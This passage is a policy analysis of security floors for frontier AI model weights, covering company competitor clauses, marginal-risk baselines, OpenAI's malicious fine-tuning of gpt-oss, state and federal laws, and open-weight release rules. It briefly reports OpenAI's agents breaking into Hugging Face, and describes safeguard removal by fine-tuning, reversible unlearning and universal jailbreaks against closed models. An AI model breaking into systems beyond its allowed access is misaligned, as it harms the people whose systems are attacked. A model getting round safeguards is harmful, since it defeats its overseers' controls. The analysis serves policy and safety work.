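A company can drop its commitments under any voluntary policy. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that earlier versions had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Anthropic must still publish each revision by the day it takes effect and list what changed, and its board approves revisions after consulting a separate trust. The appendix on competitors does not specifically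 require Anthropic to announce which situation applies, so outsiders would have to look in the company's regular risk reports.

Anthropic also recommends basing the required security on the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, since companies and states within it would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. If China joined such a regime, for example, SL4 might no longer be necessary everywhere. Unlike the other clauses, which lower protection because someone else was careless, this one would reward a shared floor by lowering protection once the danger had fallen.

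The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a broader condition. The company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google has since revised the framework, so this wording indicates the company's reasoning in 2025 but not necessarily its current promise.

The three clauses differ most in how far protection can fall:

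| | EU Code | OpenAI (2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Somebody publishes a more capable model | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | A close competitor lacks strong safety measures |
| Effect on weight security | The commitment no longer applies to the weaker model | Unclear, because "safeguards" may or may not include it | No promise to reach SL4; ASL-3 stays |
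| Main condition | None beyond the comparison | No meaningful increase in overall risk | Existing protections continue |
| Disclosure | No separate notice | Public acknowledgement | General duties to publish risk reports and policy changes |

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

All these clauses rely on the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what attackers can already do without it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) traces the concept to a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a precaution loses its developer money and customers without making anyone much safer. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will determine how fast AI advances.

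The argument is fairly strong for filters on a public service, because a user refused by one company can go to another or download a model. It is also strong for weight security once the weights of an equally dangerous model are public. It is much weaker when the careless rival keeps its model closed, because an attacker still has to steal that model and may fail. OpenAI's trigger includes models that a rival has developed but not released, so for theft it covers more cases than the argument supports.

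Results also depend on the baseline. A model may add a lot compared with a search engine, a little compared with the best open-weight model, and nothing compared with a closed model that a determined user can trick. Zhang notes that comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

A further objection is that the baseline moves. Bengio and colleagues' warning about a series of acceptable releases can be put in numbers. Suppose developers agree that anyone may publish a model that scores at most *ε* points above the best downloadable one on a test of dangerous ability. If the best score today is *b*₀, then after *n* releases the best score can be as high as

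$$b_n = b_0 + n\varepsilon$$

In an invented example, today's best open-weight model scores 50, human experts score 80, and the rule allows each release to add 3 points. After ten such releases, anyone can download expert-level help, although every developer followed the rule and could truthfully describe its own contribution as marginal.

Defenders of the marginal approach can reply that a developer achieves nothing by refusing to take a step if somebody else takes it the following month. That argument works when outsiders take the steps, but fails if the developers who rely on the baseline are also raising it.

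A fixed baseline would avoid the problem. OpenAI already uses one to define its High level in biology, which is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Under these definitions, a capability counts as no less dangerous after others have published it. But the companies still use the moving baseline when they decide how much protection such a capability requires. The drawback of a fixed baseline is that it can oblige a company to guard a model even when an equally capable one has been on the internet for a year.

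### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it

OpenAI made both kinds of comparison when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They did this because testing the models only as released would have missed what attackers could do after retraining them.

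For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and used reinforcement learning to train a web-browsing version of the model on them. For hacking, they trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text. They then compared the trained models with other open-weight and closed models on tests of dangerous capabilities.

The modified gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. Compared with existing open-weight models, it might have marginally increased the biology capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues report that these findings contributed to the decision to publish.

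The comparison with o3 is the better argument. It does not depend on what other developers do, so OpenAI did not need its clause on less careful rivals. If o3 was correctly rated below High, a weaker model was also below High. The comparison with other open-weight models supports only the narrower conclusion that publishing gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already download that August. It does not show that what they could already download was safe.

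This distinction matters for the biology results Zhang describes. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. A small difference from the baseline is less reassuring when the baseline is near expert level, at least on this test. The small difference may also mean that the test could no longer separate strong models.

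Malicious fine-tuning gives a more realistic upper estimate than ordinary testing, but only for the time of the test. OpenAI's researchers had more skill and computing power than most criminals, so they may have overstated what attackers could do with gpt-oss in 2025. Later attackers will have better training methods and tools, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the weights. Capture-the-flag exercises also leave out much of a real intrusion, such as staying hidden from defenders for weeks.

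The study could not justify weaker protection for OpenAI's closed models either. o3 beat even the modified gpt-oss, so it was not "inferior" to gpt-oss on those tests, and the release of gpt-oss alone would not have exempted o3 under the EU Code. The comparison that supported publishing gpt-oss was therefore also a reason to keep protecting o3.

### Signatories that publish weights

Other companies besides OpenAI promise to guard weights and also publish some. Amazon, another signatory of the EU Code, published the weights of Ergo in December 2026, and Meta and Zhipu, which both signed the Seoul pledge, have released open-weight models.

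Under the EU Code, an open-weight release by one signatory can end another's duty to protect a weaker model. Amazon's release of Ergo on 1 December did not change any signatory's duties, because the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro had come out four weeks earlier. If Amazon had published first and regulators accepted the Progress Index, Ergo's release would have exempted every signatory's closed models that scored below it.

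The Code does restrain such releases, but through its safety commitments. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must decide that its risks are acceptable. Their safeguards must suit the way they release it and be robust enough against attempts to remove them, including fine-tuning. One suggested safeguard is to hold back the weights at first, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. A signatory's obvious remaining argument for publishing a dangerous model whose refusals are easy to train away is that people can already download something similar.

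## Choosing what to protect, how strongly and for how long

Anyone designing a floor has to decide which models it covers, how strong the protection must be and when it may end. The EU exemption is one answer, but simpler and stricter ones exist. The best choice depends mostly on how far ahead a model is and whether its developer has released it.

### Four possible designs

Developers could drop the shared floor and let each company decide how to guard its own weights. No company would then fall behind rivals because it had signed an agreement they hadn't, and nobody would have to negotiate a standard. Companies would still protect weights that cost them billions, but probably too little, since a theft mostly harms other people.

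A single level for every closed model would be the easiest floor to check, because an auditor would need no benchmark scores and nobody could argue about whether a model was "inferior". But the level would be hard to choose. SL4 for everything would make a company guard last year's model as tightly as its best one, even if anybody could download something better. Companies would resist the expense and might settle on SL3 for all, which would leave their best models exposed to state spies.

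A third design requires strong protection only for models that are ahead of the best open-weight one, and lets it end when they are overtaken. This puts the money where theft adds something, but a loose comparison can end the protection too early. A stricter rule would compare each dangerous ability *k* separately. Let *s*ₖ(*c*) be the closed model's score with its safeguards off, and *s*ₖ(*o*) the score of an open-weight model *o* after an attacker's kind of fine-tuning. Strong protection would end only if

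$$\max_{o}\, s_k(o) \ge s_k(c) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } k$$

where ε is a margin for measurement error. Under this rule, Claude Mythos Preview would have kept its protection after GLM-5.3 came out, because it still led by 57% to 54.4% on ExploitBench. That may have been longer than necessary for this one ability. But protecting a model for too long costs some extra security spending, while stopping too early could give a thief an ability that nobody can download.

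The fourth design reserves the strongest protection for unreleased models, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes. No open-weight model matches them, and customers can't distil them. They also run in fewer places, so strict limits on access disrupt less of the business, though they slow the researchers who use the models. But the duty ends on release day, even though the weights are as valuable to a thief as they were the day before. A company could escape the duty by releasing a model early. Outsiders also can't check whether a company is following the rule for models they don't know exist.

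### Two invented models

Suppose a company has two models. Model A is on sale and two months ahead of the best open-weight model. Model B is unreleased and nine months ahead. As in the earlier examples, better security cuts the chance of theft by 10 percentage points, and a thief would do $1 billion of extra harm a month. Another developer with poor security has a model as good as A, and there is a 40% chance that the thief would get that model anyway. Nobody outside the company has anything like B. Better security costs $300 million per model.

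| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What theft adds | Two months of unmonitored use | Nine months of an ability that nobody can buy or download |
| Other routes to the ability | Distillation, or theft from the outsider | What employees know |
| Value of protection before counting the outsider | $200 million | $900 million |
| Value after counting the outsider | $120 million | $900 million |
| Monthly harm at which the protection pays for itself | $2.5 billion | $333 million |

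The stronger protection is worth buying for B but not for A. The difference is larger if thieves keep trying throughout the period instead of striking on the first day. In that case, if the protection reduces the risk by 2 percentage points a month, it is worth $24 million for A and $810 million for B.

Readers who have no confidence in the $1 billion figure can use the last row instead. The spending on A is justified only if a thief would do more than $2.5 billion of extra harm a month. For B, the threshold is about an eighth of that. The calculation also leaves out what a rival state would gain by using B for its own AI research, which strengthens the case for protecting B.

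Other facts could reverse the answers. If Model A is two months ahead on average but nine months ahead at hacking, the company should use the nine-month figure. If A could help somebody make a pathogen, the possible harm might well exceed $2.5 billion a month. If B were exceptional only at proving theorems, a thief could do little damage with it, though a rival laboratory might still want it.

A and B can also be the same model at different times. If the company releases B after four months, B is still five months ahead, and protecting it is worth $500 million. A floor that covered only unreleased models would stop protecting B too soon.

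These results support tiered protection. All closed weights would get a basic level, perhaps SL3, to guard against criminals and disgruntled employees. A model that is well ahead on any dangerous ability would get stronger protection, whether or not it is on sale, and an unreleased model far ahead of everyone would get the strongest protection the company can achieve. Protection would return to the basic level only after an open-weight model had passed the stricter comparison.

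### Laws that apply without a signature

A combination like this would still cover only signatories, but a law can apply to companies that refuse to sign. Nearly all the frontier AI frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, require weights to be protected against unauthorised access. It is harder to say how much protection they require.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not set a required security level. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. A company could comply by promising SL2 and meeting it. It also has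 a reason to keep its framework vague, because the state can fine it for breaking its own commitments.

Under SB 53, developers must report the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a spy agency quietly copied an unreleased model, the developer would not have to report the theft itself, and other companies might never learn that they faced the same attacker.

SB 53 is stricter than the EU exemption on marginal risk. It lets developers leave information out of their assessment of catastrophic risk if the information is publicly accessible in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A company therefore can't dismiss its model's help with a biological weapon by pointing out that an open-weight model gives the same help.

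New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same clause on unreleased weights and the same narrow definition of an incident. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's comparison, calls the required frameworks identical, though New York's text asks for a description "in detail", which may make vagueness harder to defend. The other differences are mostly in enforcement:

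| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Fines of this size are small compared with the cost of serious security. But New York's new office can impose further reporting requirements, and could perhaps use that power to make developers state which attackers they can stop.

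Both laws can bind large American companies that refused to sign the EU Code, such as Meta. Their reach abroad is less certain. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to Californian developers, while New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Alibaba's revenue is far above the threshold, but smaller Chinese developers may fall below it, and a state would struggle to fine a company with no American assets. The California Legislature acknowledged that smaller developers, or those behind the frontier, might later need further legislation.

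### The proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals under discussion in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use.

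SAFE's evaluators may matter more for weight security than blocking releases, because a blocked model can still be stolen. The evaluators would know which unreleased models exist and could check whether a company was protecting them as promised. SAFE would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could keep unreleased models from getting so far ahead.

Earlier versions of FRONTIER dealt with theft more directly. Roll Call reported that the draft preceding the bill required frameworks to cover the security of nonpublic weights. Licensed outside verifiers would have checked compliance twice a year, and violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the version introduced in July, which treated unauthorised access to weights as an incident even if nobody was hurt. That clause would close the gap in the state laws, but Trahan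 has since revised the bill and the clause may have changed.

Timing is also a problem because most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, although emergency orders to halt a model could come almost at once. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, and they could close a gap of that size at least twice before the main rules applied. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Under a pledge, those auditors could also check weight security.

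### China's draft export controls

American law has little power over DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, but they are subject to Chinese law. AsiaOne reported that on 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would control the overseas deployment of restricted models but not foreign customers' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already made public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

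Export controls forbid a company to send a technology abroad but don't require the company to protect it from theft, so they are not a security standard. They could still make Chinese developers more careful with closed weights, since the state would have declared an interest in where those weights go.

For open-weight models, licensing matters most before the first release, when even a simplified process might let Beijing stop or delay a dangerous model. But if the final rules approve open releases almost automatically, publishing a model would be easier than deploying a closed one overseas, which would give developers another reason to publish. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, which fits screening better than near-automatic approval, though it also said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

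### Rules for releasing open-weight models

Z.ai, which releases open-weight models, produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI in November. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because anyone can modify it and nobody can monitor it. They want developers to judge a model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, because one skilled team can strip the safeguards and republish the result for everyone else.

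The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can release a green model with open weights. They stage or restrict the release of a yellow model, for example by giving vetted researchers access first. They suspend the release of a red model, which has crossed a fixed threshold for hacking, biological weapons or another severe danger. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai held back for two weeks, as an example of a staged release.

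They also scale the checks to a model's distance from the closed frontier. A release that would exceed closed models gets the most intensive testing and a third-party audit, one at the same level gets standard tests, and one well below gets lighter treatment. Like other moving baselines, this has the flaw that the checks loosen as closed models improve. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 was almost level with the best closed model of April but 24 points behind the best of August, so it would qualify for lighter checks in August even though it was no less useful to an attacker. The audit would also apply rarely, since open-weight models seldom overtake closed ones. The fixed red lines protect better, but Z.ai would judge whether its own model had crossed them.

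Özcan and colleagues would let a developer publish a model only if it provides credible evidence that the model's risks can be managed. It may be impossible to provide that evidence for a very capable model. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Strictly requiring proof could therefore amount to a ban on publishing very capable models, while blocking only models known to be dangerous would let some dangerous ones through.

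Zhang suggests a smaller improvement that both sides could accept. Before testing, developers would state which attackers they have in mind, including the attackers' skills, money, organisation and time, much as medical researchers register their planned analysis before a trial. A company could then no longer call a model safe without disclosing that it had tested it only against amateurs.

### Safeguards that survive release

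Release rules could be looser if some safeguards stayed in place after people downloaded a model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) set out 16 unsolved problems in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards expensive.

The most promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe one filter that used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also threw out many harmless documents. Filtering has sharply reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology in several studies, but it did little for OpenAI's gpt-oss, which suggests that the results depend on how the filtering is done.

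"Unlearning", which trains a finished model to remove its knowledge of a dangerous subject, works less well than filtering the training data. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can reverse unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Users can also get around filtering by giving the model the missing documents and letting it reason from them.

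Filtering training data looks less suitable for limiting hacking ability. A model needs to understand software flaws to write secure code, and developers want their models to code well. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai set out to make its model better at coding and finding flaws, but the model's ability to exploit flaws grew more than Z.ai intended. Filtering the original training data would not obviously have prevented that.

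If open-weight developers did filter dangerous biology out of their training data, their models could catch up in general ability but stay behind in that one dangerous area. This longer lag would make it more valuable to protect a closed model that had the missing knowledge. Closed developers can use the same method to reduce what a thief gains, because it is hard to extract knowledge from a stolen model that was never trained on it. They would then have to give up some legitimate uses in medicine or keep the knowledge in a separate model with stronger protection.

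### Whether to restrict open release

Responding to the launch of GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 17 August that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with such models, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks before. Neither fact makes the warning wrong, but the break-in shows that keeping weights closed does not guarantee control.

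Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, draws the opposite lesson from that attack. The company defended itself with an open-weight model, and Delangue argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI told TechCrunch that this was overstated. Papadatos said that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, so the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

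SaferAI's tests support part of this. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Closed models are not reliably safe either. The Next Web notes that Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks" in closed models from xAI and Google. These prompts defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, though the companies can still patch their models.

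Delangue is right that some defenders need a model they control, but as Papadatos points out, most can't act on what it finds as quickly as an attacker can. The slow repairs after Project Glasswing support that point. They also suggest that restricting models will achieve little unless somebody pays for the repairs.

Lambert's case against restriction depends less on defenders. Lambert expects models like GLM-5.3 to bring a costly and turbulent period that society can manage, and the autumn of 2026 fits that forecast so far. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also suggested in August that the alarm might exceed the threat, but it relied on July's tests of Kimi K3, which GLM-5.3 soon made out of date. Lambert's argument is stronger because it allows for a model that can build exploits. But it applies only to hacking at about the level of April's best closed model, not to far stronger hacking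 models or to biology, where defences take much longer to build.

People who want to restrict open release have more reason than anyone to want a strong security floor. If governments stopped developers from publishing dangerous models, a stolen copy would stay valuable for longer, and a single leak could undo the restriction.

### When to revise the floor

A floor set in December 2026 could be wrong by the following spring. Signatories should agree in advance what would make them change it:

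| Sign | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models make partial progress on a dangerous ability, even without a full success | Speed up repairs and test more often |
| An open-weight model passes the strict comparison on every dangerous ability | Reduce protection of the matched closed model to the basic level |
| A closed outsider matches or overtakes the signatories | Recruit or help the outsider before raising the signatories' own level |
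| Major open-weight developers stop publishing their best models | Expect a longer lag and protect released models for longer |
| Companies keep their best models internal for longer | Strengthen protection of unreleased models |
| Someone steals a signatory's weights | Warn the other signatories at once and check for shared weaknesses |

If a developer outside the agreement overtook the signatories, their models would no longer be the most valuable ones to steal, and extra security at the signatory companies would do little to keep the most advanced capabilities from spreading.

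SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, which is too slow for this purpose. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in August. Even quarterly reviews could have missed that rise, so signatories also need a rule that lets a new test result trigger an immediate review.
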